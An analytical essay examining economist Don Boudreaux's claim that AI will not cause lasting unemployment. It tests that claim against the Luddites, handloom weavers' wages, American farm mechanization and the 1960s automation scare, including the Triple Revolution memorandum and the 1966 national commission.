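# Don Boudreaux on AI job fears and earlier panics about machines and work

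## What Boudreaux claims and where he claims it

Donald J. Boudreaux is an American economist who argues that artificial intelligence will not put people out of work for good, just as power looms, tractors and computers did not. He is answering the fear of technological unemployment, which is joblessness that arises when machines or methods do work people used to do. John Maynard Keynes wrote about it in 1930, and RealClearPolicy's *Does Artificial Intelligence Really Reduce Jobs?* (2022) quotes his worry that ways of economising on labour would outrun "the pace at which we can find new uses for" it. Boudreaux thinks this worry repeats a mistake at least two centuries old, and he has said so since 2011, mostly in short letters and blog posts.

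Boudreaux is a professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia, where he chaired the department from 2001 to 2009, according to the university's *Donald J Boudreaux*. He also holds a chair for the study of free-market capitalism at the university's Mercatus Center. The center's biography, *Donald J. Boudreaux*, lists his specialties as globalization and trade, law and economics, and antitrust, but not labor economics. Much of his writing about machines began as an argument about imports.

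Boudreaux publishes mainly on Cafe Hayek, a blog he created with the economist Russ Roberts. He posts letters there that he has written to newspaper editors and to readers who send him questions. A typical letter is two or three paragraphs long, with a historical example and perhaps a few figures. He has also written newspaper columns, and the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) lists him as an associate senior research fellow. On Cafe Hayek he announces a column for AIER about minimum wages. I found no column of his about machines or AI at AIER or on its site, The Daily Economy. AIER's articles on AI by other writers are not evidence of his views, so this account of them relies on his letters and posts.

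### What he denies

Boudreaux insists that machines destroy jobs. Labor-saving technology is any tool or method that yields the same output with fewer hours of human work, and in a January 2017 essay he treats the loss of particular jobs as proof that labor has been saved. In Cafe Hayek's *A Protectionist is Someone Who…* (2018), he calls job-destroying activities "an incessant feature of the modern market economy" and includes electrification, pesticides and computers among them. His point about trade depends on this. In *Trade Destroys Only a Tiny Fraction of All Jobs that are Routinely Destroyed* (2018), he says that competition and innovation constantly destroy American jobs and that imports account for only a very small share of the total losses.

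Boudreaux accepts that economic change displaces some workers from particular jobs, but he denies that it permanently raises unemployment across the whole economy. He draws this distinction most clearly in *Think of All the Jobs Central Heating Destroyed* (Foundation for Economic Education, 2017). Before central heating, a household might cut and haul fifteen to twenty tons of wood a year, and women carried much of it indoors. Heating, running water and appliances freed many of those women to take paid work. Boudreaux answers "Of course" to whether these women displaced some men from particular jobs, and "Of course not" to whether they caused a permanent increase in unemployment. He grants that labor markets have "frictions", some natural and some man-made, but doubts that the natural ones are worse now than they used to be.

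So he would not be wrong just because AI had eliminated some occupations. A bad decade for the people in those occupations would not refute him either, because he never says how many years count as "lasting" or "permanent".

In some pieces he claims more than this. In 2015 he wrote that living standards had improved after every labor-saving advance in market economies since the Industrial Revolution. In *R.I.* (2018), an e-mail about the physicist Stephen Hawking's fears for middle-class jobs, he added that average real wages had risen during Hawking's lifetime. These claims need their own evidence, because pay can fall even when everyone has a job. The damage would then show up in wages or in the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits), but not in the unemployment rate.

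### How the argument changed between 2015 and 2026

Boudreaux had made most of his arguments before 2015. In *More Luddism* (2011), he answered Martin Ford, a writer who feared that machines would end up doing everything, with two replies he still uses. One was that Ford was two hundred years behind the times, since the Luddites had feared the same thing when they began breaking textile machines in 1811. The other was that a world in which machines did everything would have no unmet wants, and so no poverty.

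In his 2015 posts, Boudreaux argues from history. He lists old tools, notes that none of them produced permanent mass idleness, and expects the same of new ones. In 2017 he turned to explaining why. *Robots Substitute for Jobs, Not Human Creativity* (2017), a letter to a worried reader, argues against what economists call the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. Boudreaux holds that the number of tasks people can usefully do for one another is "practically unlimited".

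That July, in a letter to the Washington Post, Boudreaux (2017) described the mechanism he relies on, the release of resources. When a firm needs fewer workers and materials, the ones it no longer needs become available for other uses. Projects that were too expensive while labor was tied up elsewhere become profitable, and entrepreneurs hire for them. He thinks this would happen even if the firms burned their extra profits, because the freed labor matters more than the money.

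In *I'm Still Not the Least Worried About AI Causing Lasting Unemployment* (2019), an e-mail to a student, Boudreaux gives three reasons for his view. The first is his earlier argument about tools. The second, from the economist George Selgin, is that firms adopt labor-saving methods mainly when wages rise, so their adoption is a sign that labor is scarce. The third is that no robot is more human-like than a human, yet huge growth in the labor force has not caused lasting unemployment.

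The recent letters rely less on history. *If ONLY An Earthly Heaven Were On the Horizon* (2025) and *Unfortunately, AI Won't Cause Massive "Unemployment"* (2026) focus on scarcity, the condition in which people want more than the available means can produce. Boudreaux argues that there will be work for people to do as long as scarcity lasts. He mentions the hand-weavers in the February 2026 letter only to show how old the prediction is. His conclusion has stayed the same for fifteen years, but he now supports it with a different argument. Critics can answer an argument from past cases by saying that AI is a different sort of case, whereas an argument from unmet wants, if sound, would hold without any past cases.

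### Every labor-saving device is a robot

The historical argument depends on the premise that AI belongs in the same class as the older tools. Boudreaux draws this premise from an idea he thinks he stole from the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. In a December 2015 post, *Robots Are Nothing New*, he describes it as "the insight that all labor-saving devices are robots". On this view, wheels, buckets, spades and hoes are robots, and the metal plough was a more advanced robot than the wooden one. He also counts bags of ammonium nitrate, refrigerated railroad cars and sturdier shipping crates as robots, because each let fewer people supply the same amount of food.

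He used the same headline in August 2016 for a letter to the Washington Post. This second *Robots Are Nothing New* has his longest list, which runs from the wheel, the lever and the bucket through the plough, the sail and the printing press to the washing machine, the flush toilet and the microprocessor. He had applied a similar idea to trade in *Protectionism echoes Luddism*, a 2011 column for the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review. In it he imagined a country called Technologia whose unpaid workers have names like "Motor", "Stamper" and "Software", and asked why anyone would fear its exports.

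Boudreaux is right that a bucket and a language model can both reduce the hours of human work needed for a given output. In the 2015 post, he calls this the "essence" of the matter and the rest superficial. But sharing this trait doesn't establish that they have the same effects. What happens to a worker whose task a machine takes over depends on which other tasks are left, and his definition doesn't cover that.

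### The exchange with Zeynep Tufekci

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised roughly this problem in "The Machines Are Coming", a New York Times essay of April 19, 2015. According to the extracts in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015), she wrote that machines could already process ordinary speech, read facial expressions, classify personality types and help decide whom to hire, and that software was reproducing much of what people regard as expertise, knowledge and intuition. Tufekci thought it insufficient to reply, as optimists do, that the world went through the same thing in the Industrial Revolution and that more education will get workers through. She argued that "one historical example is no guarantee of future events" and that trying to stay ahead of the machines would fail.

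In a letter to the paper that month, Boudreaux said Tufekci was mistaken to treat the Industrial Revolution as the only example. Citing McCloskey, he replied that labor-saving technology has appeared throughout human history and only came faster after that revolution. His earlier examples were moveable type, domesticated oxen and horses, fishing nets, buckets and barrels, and simple tools such as the knife, the wheel, the pulley and the lever. His later ones were electricity, the internal-combustion engine, the assembly line, chemical fertilizers and pesticides, refrigeration and information technology. He wrote that none of these had caused "permanent and widespread increases in involuntary human idleness". He also made the claim about living standards and, contrary to what he took Tufekci to be suggesting, extended it to the past few decades.

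Boudreaux corrects the count of past cases but doesn't address whether any number of them could amount to a guarantee, or the remark about a losing battle. He also passes over a large part of Tufekci's essay. Her example was a call-center worker in the Philippines who expected to lose his job because a supervisor's code had failed. She complained that technology makes workers easier to replace and so shifts power to employers. This can happen while everybody is still employed, so a record of low unemployment is irrelevant to her complaint.

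### Does a long list count as many trials?

Boudreaux's list of past inventions shows less than it appears to, because the tools from before the Industrial Revolution generally could not have caused the unemployment he says did not follow. For most of the time in which people were adopting ploughs, pulleys and buckets, most households grew their own food and relatively few people lived on a wage. In a household like that, a better plough shortened the day or fed another child, and nobody had a job to lose. Nobody was counting the unemployed either. Moveable type is a partial exception, since it took work from paid copyists.

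The later tools are real tests, and they span many industries and countries, but Boudreaux's own mechanism implies that they are not independent of one another. If tractors released the workers who then filled the new factories, the tractor and the assembly line were parts of a single expansion. He therefore has more independent tests than Tufekci's one example, but far fewer than two dozen.

The later cases are also alike in that each machine took over some kinds of work and left others that people still did better or more cheaply. Farm hands could go into factories, and factory hands into offices. The record supports the claim that displaced workers find other work when there is work of this kind to go to. Tufekci worried that machines were moving into the expertise and judgment that earlier generations had retreated to. Adding more tools to the list doesn't answer that worry, because no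 tool on it did that. The inference from the old cases to the new one depends entirely on the premise that every labor-saving device is a robot, which Tufekci's examples put in doubt.

Kevin Drum made a related point in Mother Jones (2013), using some of the same tools as examples. He argued that Thomas Malthus, the economist who claimed around 1798 that lasting progress was impossible, was right about all of history up to then. In Drum's account, the moldboard plough, the printing press and the lateen sail had not made life better, but mechanical power then did. Boudreaux's own writing partly supports this. His 2011 column dates the rise of ordinary people above the level of serfs and peasants to the mid-nineteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with his 2016 statement that robots have made people more prosperous "for eons". Drum's example is about living standards, which improved,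 so it is not evidence that mass joblessness is coming. It does show that a new kind of technology can end thousands of years of similar outcomes.

McCloskey has better evidence than the list of tools. In Reason's *The Myth of Technological Unemployment*, which Cafe Hayek dates to the August/September 2017 issue, McCloskey notes that about 1.7 million of America's roughly 160 million civilian jobs disappear every month. That is a little over one percent a month, and well over ten percent a year. If the people in those jobs never worked again, a third of the labor force would be idle within a few years. This doesn't happen, so huge numbers of people must be finding new work. These figures measure job losses in a modern wage economy, so they are far more relevant than the bucket. But they cover jobs lost for every reason, including bankruptcies and mergers. They also describe an economy in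 which employers still want people for most things, and the dispute is about whether that will continue.

### What would a counterexample look like?

A case against Boudreaux would have to show that a labor-saving technology caused a permanent rise in joblessness across the economy. But nobody can observe that a rise is permanent, and without a time limit, a defender can describe twenty bad years as a slow adjustment.

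Boudreaux could explain a failed prediction in other ways. In the July 2017 letter, he makes the prediction conditional on a price system that works "with reasonable freedom", and in the central-heating piece he distinguishes man-made frictions from natural ones. Economists routinely and legitimately attach such conditions to their claims. But every real economy has regulations that someone could blame, so the claim can be tested only if the conditions are fixed in advance.

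Boudreaux suggests some usable measures in the April 2017 letter, which compares 1950 with 2017. Between those years the unemployment rate fell from 5.3 to 4.5 percent, and the labor-force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, rose from 59.2 to 63.0 percent. The second figure matters because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking. But participation also changes when women enter paid work or the population ages. A reasonable test might use the participation rate of people between about 25 and 54, few of whom are studying or retired. If that rate fell as machines spread and was still down a full business cycle or two later, with no recession or change in benefits to explain it, that would be strong evidence against him.

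AI has not produced such a case so far. In August 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he did see likely effects on entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). In a column excerpted on the blog Afflictor, the economics writer Noah Smith once called it very shaky to infer that machines will never replace workers because they never have before. For Labor Day 2026, he published *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*. A severe slump in entry-level hiring would count against Boudreaux's claim only if it spread to the rest of the economy and lasted.

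## The hand-weavers and the mechanization of farming

The oldest precedent Boudreaux uses is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In his February 2026 letter to the Wall Street Journal, he writes that predictions of mass unemployment have been commonplace since British hand-weavers, led by "the fictional Ned Ludd", warned that power looms "spelled doom for ordinary workers". Ludd was fictional, as Boudreaux says, but many Luddites were not weavers, few had ever faced a power loom, and most were complaining about pay.

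### Who broke which machines

The attacks began among framework knitters. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) dates the first frame-smashing under Ludd's name to 11 March 1811, in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold. The knitters already worked on machines, since the stocking frame was more than two hundred years old, but they objected to how their employers were using it. Wide frames produced broad fabric that workers cut up and sewed into stockings. According to the knitting-history site Knitting Together, these "cut-ups" took less time and skill, so knitters earned less for making them. The knitters also objected to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship the law required.

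A Nottingham magistrate explained the quarrel in a letter of February 1812, which appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* Before the trouble started, a fifth of the frame workers in many places had no work, and some hosiers (stocking merchants) offered them jobs at reduced pay. Hosiers who paid more were then undersold in London. The frame-breakers mostly targeted the underpayers, and once returned some cloth that one of the frame-breakers had taken. But a reward poster in the same collection describes an attack on five frames whose operators signed a statement that they were working at the full rate of pay.

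Boudreaux's description fits Lancashire best. Cotton weavers there faced steam-powered looms in large factories, and crowds from food riots joined the raids. In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the new shearing frame threatened their whole trade. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, conclude that the croppers clearly wanted to slow mechanization, while the Nottingham workers cared more about low wages and work practices.

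Some of the Luddites' modern defenders go too far the other way. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the Luddites weren't afraid of machines, only of their social effects and of who controlled them. That is hard to reconcile with an attack at Linthwaite, in Yorkshire. A servant testified in March 1812 that thirty or more disguised men had broken shears and a brushing machine there. Their leader threatened to blow up the premises if they came back and found any machinery set up.

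The movement faded once the government lifted its wartime restrictions on trade, food prices eased and some employers gave way on wages. Soldiers and spies suppressed what remained of it, and The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. Binfield takes the way the movement ended as evidence that machinery was not its main cause. If so, the Luddites are a poor example of people who wrongly predicted mass unemployment. Most of them feared the ruin of their own pay and trades.

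Boudreaux's answer to the fear that machines take jobs was in print by March 1812, when someone signing himself "An Old Weaver" published a handbill in Manchester. He told spinners and weavers that machinery had quadrupled their numbers. Cheaper thread made cloth cheaper, he wrote, which raised demand for both trades. He compared the rioters to ferrymen who had rioted over a new bridge.

### What happened to the weavers

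The handbill was right about the recent past. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how spinning machines made yarn so cheap in the late eighteenth century that handloom weaving boomed, and many former spinners took it up. Their employment figures for the cotton industry, in thousands, are below.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers |
|---|---|---|
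| 1788 | 108 | 60 |
| 1806 | 184 | 90 |
| 1820 | 240 | 126 |
| 1831 | 240 | 187 |
| 1847 | 53 | 277 |
| 1862 | 3 | 452 |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. A weaver earned about 240 old pence (one pound) a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Prices did not fall enough to make up for this, so real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income had bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800, but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

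Power looms can't explain all of this. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when weaving factories employed only 11,000 people. In the first decade of the century, the power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Weaving was easy to learn, so people kept entering the trade while its pay fell. The war with France had also disrupted exports, and the weavers of Royton, near Manchester, blamed it for their distress in a handbill of 1808. The power loom did its worst damage later. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the power loom before 1820 than these numbers readily support, though the weavers were clearly ruined by the 1830s.

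Boudreaux's central claim still holds. Employment in cotton rose from 168,000 in 1788 to 455,000 in 1862, and Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that Britain had no mass unemployment in the early nineteenth century. But a man who was weaving at 25 in 1806 was 49 in 1830, and by then his trade paid less than a third of what it had. Moving into factory work was hard because the early factories hired mostly women and children, and before the 1820s they did not grow fast enough to take in many weavers. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence for factory discipline. Mokyr and colleagues call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair" and point out that the weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators, but for the weavers themselves it lasted a working life.

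So mechanization can do lasting harm to the workers it displaces even if it doesn't cause lasting unemployment. The economist David Ricardo came to a similar view. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but two years later he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of his *Principles*. Mokyr and colleagues read him as still expecting higher productivity to raise the demand for labor in the long run.

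### Did British workers as a whole gain?

In his December 2015 post, Boudreaux says that when labor-saving inventions began to come much faster, about two hundred years ago, ordinary people's living standards rose "magnificently". They eventually did, but Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, calculates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent. Allen attributes the early lag to the new techniques, which raised the demand for capital and so the rate of profit. Owners saved and invested out of those profits, but investment didn't catch up with what the technology required until the middle of the nineteenth century, and wages kept pace with output only after that.

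Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this. Using newer data, he finds that output per worker rose by 15.9 percent between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by 11.6 percent, a much smaller gap. He also argues that anyone measuring the labor share should adjust wages for the prices of what workers produced instead of what they bought. The choice matters because Britain exported a lot of cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper. On Crafts's figures the labor share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, while Allen has it falling to 44.4 percent.

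If Crafts is right, wages grew slowly because productivity did, and the owners of machines did not gain at the expense of workers as a group. That supports Boudreaux's case against people who cite the period as a warning about AI and inequality. But on either account, real wages rose slowly, by roughly 12 percent in half a century or more, which is about a fifth of one percent a year.

### Where the farm workers went

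Boudreaux describes farming in more detail than his other cases. A commenter on his blog had predicted a "coming tsunami of displaced workers". In the December 2015 post, he replied that farm jobs fell from 75 percent of American jobs in 1800 to less than 1.5 percent in 2015 without such a calamity. The "robots" he credits for this decline include trucks, airplanes and better roads, which let the best-placed regions supply everyone else.

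In his July 2017 letter, Boudreaux says that resources released from farming made whole new industries possible. He was answering the columnist Robert Samuelson, who had argued against fearing robots but conceded that the fear would be justified if firms didn't spend the money robots saved them. Suppose a farm employs ten hands at $100 a week, and a tractor lets six of them grow the same crop. Before the tractor, a furniture maker who wanted four more workers had to outbid the farm, and chairs didn't sell for enough to cover the cost. Once the farm lets four hands go, the furniture maker can afford to hire them, and the economy has the same crop plus some new chairs.

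Boudreaux doesn't say so in the letter, but this process depends heavily on wages. The chairs become profitable because the four farmhands will now accept a wage that the furniture maker can pay, which may be less than the farm paid them. Displaced workers can therefore all find new jobs and still end up poorer. How much poorer depends on how many other employers want them, and few wanted the handloom weavers.

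His claim that this works even if firms throw their extra profits "into incinerators" is harder to defend. In the example, the farm owner saves $400 a week in wages and burns it. The four hands used to spend that $400 in town, so the furniture maker can now hire them, but his customers have less money. He can sell more chairs only if prices fall enough for the remaining money to buy more goods than before, and his wage bill has to fall too, or he makes a loss. If the owner burns another $400 every week, prices have to keep falling.

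Boudreaux's condition about a free price system covers this in principle, since prices and wages could fall as far as necessary. In practice, employers are reluctant to cut wages, and debts don't shrink when prices fall, so a drop in spending tends to cause unsold goods and layoffs first. Boudreaux gives too little weight in his letter to total demand, the combined spending of households, firms and governments. A central bank could replace the burned money, but then monetary policy would be part of the reason people found work.

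Boudreaux didn't need the extreme case of the incinerator, because competition usually forces farmers to pass their savings on as cheaper food, which leaves shoppers with money to spend on chairs. His confidence has a long history. According to Econlib's *The Fear of Robots*, the classical economists around Jean-Baptiste Say accepted that new machines could cause temporary unemployment in some trades, but denied that the machines led to a general shortfall in consumption.

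The 1930s were a hard test of that view. Farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and in 1935 the labor economist Ewan Clague expected machines to go on displacing workers faster than other employers took them in. Mokyr and colleagues note that the tractor contributed to such worries. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, answered in 1939 that machines had little to do with the problem and that the price system had failed to permit new employment. Boudreaux could say the same, since his condition did not hold. But farm employment fell sharply in the 1940s and 1950s, when employers competed for workers during the war and the boom that followed. Farmers had tractors in both periods, but displaced workers found jobs much more easily when total demand was high.

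### How fast did farm jobs disappear?

The economist David Henderson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2017), reports that the number of American farm workers fell from 11.3 million in 1900 to 2.9 million in 2000. From his figures, the decline was 84,000 workers a year on average, or a compound rate of about 1.35 percent a year.

Over the same century the whole labor force grew from 27.6 million to 142.6 million. The number of workers outside farming rose from 16.3 million to 139.7 million, an increase of 123.4 million. The 8.4 million lost farm jobs equal less than 7 percent of that increase. Farming's share of the labor force fell from 41 to 2 percent, much faster than its headcount, mostly because employment outside farming grew.

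Farming shrank slowly enough on average for retirement to account for most of the decline. If people work for about forty years, some 2.5 percent of them retire each year, so farming could have shrunk at its average pace without any dismissals, simply because fewer children followed their parents onto the land. But the decline was harsher after 1930. Hours of farm work hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, then fell by 76 percent by 1970, or about 3.5 percent a year. Handloom weaving declined faster still. The number of weavers fell by about 9 percent a year between 1831 and 1847, too quickly to avoid pushing people out in mid-career. Farming is thus the gentler of Boudreaux's two precedents, and which of them AI will resemble is a separate question.

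Henderson contrasts cotton with farming. After Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery arrived, he writes, the number of English cotton spinners and weavers rose from 7,900 to 320,000 by 1796, because cheaper cloth found many more buyers. People don't eat ten times as much when food gets cheap, so farm workers had to find jobs in other industries. But strong demand for a product protects its makers only until a machine takes over their part of the work, and Henderson's account stops in 1796, just before the weavers' pay began to collapse.

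### Do firms save labor only when it is scarce?

Boudreaux also relies on George Selgin's point that firms adopt labor-saving methods mainly when wages rise. In Cafe Hayek's *The Economic Logic of Robots* (2016), Selgin complains about economists who argue as if technology "had a mind of its own". Boudreaux agrees and adds that inventive effort is scarce, so businesses direct it to tasks for which workers have become hard to get. In *How Much Automation Is there in Chad?* (2017), he writes that "automation is not automatic". Wages rise when workers have better opportunities elsewhere, so on this view automation cannot produce a glut of labor.

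In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) asked why American farmers took decades to give up horses, even though tractors were about as cheap in the 1920s as in the 1940s. They built a model in which a farmer chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land, and fed it the actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960. Farming with horses took more labor, so it became expensive when wages rose. Farm wages were flat until 1930, halved in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s. The model closely predicts the actual number of tractors, including the surge after 1940.

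This supports Selgin on the timing. But when Manuelli and Seshadri reran the model with wages frozen at their 1910 level, it still predicted about 70 percent of the tractors that farmers had in the late 1950s. When they froze tractor quality at its 1910 level instead, the model predicted far too few. Farmers compare the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine that does the same work, so higher wages and better tractors both favor the machine. Only higher wages, though, are a sign that workers have better options elsewhere. The study also finds that "push factors", meaning the replacement of muscle by machines, were very important in moving people to the cities. It cannot explain why wages rose, because the model takes them as given.

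Laws can also raise wages. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders and found that a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8 percent. Firms responded to the higher wage, but it was not evidence of better opportunities. Selgin allowed for this in 2016, when he blamed minimum-wage laws for both the machines and the unemployment. His argument therefore applies only where the market sets the wage.

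The power loom is a more awkward case for Selgin's argument, because no minimum wage was involved. Between 1814 and 1833, the weekly earnings of a weaving family near Colne, in Lancashire, fell from 52 shillings to 12. In roughly the same years, mill owners increased the number of power looms about fortyfold. They replaced hand labor even as it got cheaper, because the looms were improving faster. Selgin's defenders could reply that British wages in general were high. Allen notes that in the eighteenth century only the Low Countries matched them in Europe or Asia, which may be why it paid to develop such machines in Britain at all. But that would explain only where the power loom came from. High general wages did not help the weavers, whose own labor was plentiful.

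## The automation scare of the 1960s

In Cafe Hayek's *Unfortunately, the Job of the Good Economist Will Never be Destroyed* (2015), Boudreaux calls the fear that technology will destroy most jobs "ancient". His only example from the 1960s in that piece is the milkman, a job that was disappearing during Boudreaux's childhood as ordinary households bought refrigerators. He does not appear to have written about *The Triple Revolution*, a 1964 memorandum that is the best-known document of the American automation scare.

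The episode is still a good test of Boudreaux's general claim. In his April 2017 letter, he doubts that robots have been "permanently ratcheting down the number of jobs". For about ten years after the Korean War, American unemployment seemed to ratchet up, with each recovery stalling at a higher rate than the one before. The yearly figures in the table below come from *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, and the monthly figures come from the economics blog Conversable Economist.

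| Date | Unemployment rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1953 | 2.9 |
| 1957 | 4.3 |
| June 1959 | 5.0 |
| May 1961 | 7.1 |
| August 1964 | 5.0 |
| February 1966 | 3.8 |

The commission's figures for the last two dates are slightly higher, at 5.1 and 4.0 percent. In 1963, someone who allowed a business cycle or two for workers to adjust could reasonably have concluded from this record that machines were causing lasting unemployment, but would have had to withdraw that conclusion by 1966.

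### What the memorandum argued

On March 22, 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent its memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. About 35 people signed it, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin and the Detroit auto worker James Boggs. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", by which they meant combining computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum is about cybernation, which the signers expected to create "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing less and less human labor.

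Most people can buy things only because they have a job. The signers argued that if machines took over production, displaced workers would have to live on unemployment insurance and welfare, so they would buy very little. Firms would then sell less than they could make, and more workers would lose their jobs. The signers concluded that the link between jobs and incomes had become the main brake on the economy, because factories could supply everyone but people without wages couldn't pay.

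This argument is about total demand as much as about machines. Most economists of the time also thought demand was too low, but they expected tax cuts and public spending to raise it. The signers thought raising it would get harder every year. They estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable rate.

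As evidence that cybernation had begun, they cited output per hour of work, which had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above its historical average. Unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or more throughout the decade. They added that the official count of four million unemployed left out people who had given up looking, and put the true number who wanted jobs at over eight million. They credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

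The signers therefore asked the government to guarantee every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", to replace the patchwork of welfare programs. For the transition, they proposed training 100,000 more teachers a year, building as many as a million low-cost homes a year, and using government licenses to control how fast cybernation spread. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald disagreed with the transition proposals in a footnote. They thought creating conventional jobs would not help for long, because machines would fill those jobs too.

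Lee White, a White House aide, replied on April 6 that officials would give the proposals "thoughtful consideration". He noted that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. According to Modern Age, more than five hundred newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum within about a year.

### The replies

Gardner Ackley, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, gave the address *Automation and Unemployment* (1964) at the University of Michigan on April 8, seventeen days after the memorandum's date. He had already written about unemployment as a failure to use the country's resources fully, complaining in one article that the rate had averaged 6 percent since 1957 and had not dropped below 5 percent in any of the previous 66 months.

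The Council as a whole did not think displaced workers were unemployable. Ben Seligman, one of the memorandum's signers, reported in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that the Council had told a Senate committee of the "proven capacity" of a free labor market to match workers with jobs. Seligman didn't believe this, and he doubted that even the $30 billion of extra demand expected from the recent tax cut would do much for miners, packinghouse workers and others whose skills employers no longer wanted.

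Yale Brozen, a business economist at the University of Chicago, came closer to Boudreaux's position. In a May 1965 lecture, published in edited form by Chicago Booth as *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, he argued that automation displaces workers but does not create unemployment. People notice the workers who lose jobs to it and overlook those who gain them. Between 1919 and 1962, the labor needed for each unit of output fell by 67 percent, while the number of jobs rose from 42 million to 68 million. Like Boudreaux, Brozen traced the fear partly to a belief in a fixed quantity, in this case the amount of goods buyers want.

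He blamed minimum wages for the remaining unemployment among unskilled workers. The federal minimum had risen from 29 percent of average factory pay in 1949 to 51 percent in 1963, when it reached $1.25 an hour. That increase may help explain why 14 percent of teenagers in the labor force had no job, about four times the adult rate. But the minimum wage can't explain why overall unemployment fell so far by February 1966, because the main federal minimum was still $1.25.

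Brozen also overstated his case. He claimed that if wages had risen more slowly, 91 million Americans would have had jobs in 1965 instead of 71 million. The commission counted only 87 million people who had worked or looked for work at any time in 1964.

The sociologist Daniel Bell, who sat on the commission, checked the memorandum's facts in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. Productivity had grown faster since the war than before it, but the biggest gains were in farming, at 5.7 percent a year, as surplus workers left for factory jobs. In manufacturing, where the signers thought computers were taking over, productivity had grown only 2.5 percent a year. Bell also cited a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees, whose agencies were among the heaviest users of computers. In three years computers had displaced 1,628 of them, and no more than 2 percent of that group, or about 33 people,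 had lost their jobs. Bell thought so few had lost their jobs because the government was growing.

He also argued that if machines had left the unskilled behind, the unskilled should have made up a growing share of the unemployed. But the economist Robert Solow had found that the shares of different occupations and industries in total unemployment had not changed over the previous decade.

### The commission of 1966

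Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August 1964. Its fourteen members included Solow, the auto workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. They reported in February 1966 and rejected the "extreme view" that the United States was about to produce so much that paid work would become obsolete. They found that technical progress had sped up in recent decades, but saw no sharp break.

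The commission explained unemployment by comparing growth in output with growth in productivity and the labor force. For the following years, it assumed that output per hour would rise by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by about 1.9 percent, while average working hours would fall by about 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output would then have to grow by about 4.3 or 4.4 percent a year to keep the unemployment rate steady. The required rate was lower in the 1950s, when the labor force was growing more slowly, but output grew by only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960 and unemployment rose. After 1960, output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year and unemployment fell. The commission blamed the earlier failure on "passive public policy".

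The commission's best-known sentence, "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work," closely resembles Boudreaux's argument. But the commission immediately added that the government had a "continuous obligation" to make purchasing power grow as fast as the economy's capacity to produce, and warned that people and factories would otherwise stand idle.

The commission also took displacement seriously. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46 percent in the seven years to 1954, and many miners lived in places with no other employers. Many of the farm workers who moved to the cities had exchanged rural poverty for "an urban ghetto". The commission recommended that the government employ people who could not find work elsewhere and guarantee families a minimum income. This was fairly close to the signers' most radical proposal, although the commission rejected their forecast.

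### Demand, free prices and unmet wants

Boudreaux argues that machines don't cause lasting unemployment because they release resources for other uses, a process that depends on free prices and unmet wants. The American economy had both conditions in May 1961, when unemployment was 7.1 percent, and in February 1966, when it was 3.8 percent, so they can't explain the drop. If anything, prices had become slightly less free, because the Council introduced wage and price guideposts in 1962 and the minimum wage went up in 1963. Spending had risen, helped by the 1964 tax cut, so the commission's explanation fits the timing much better.

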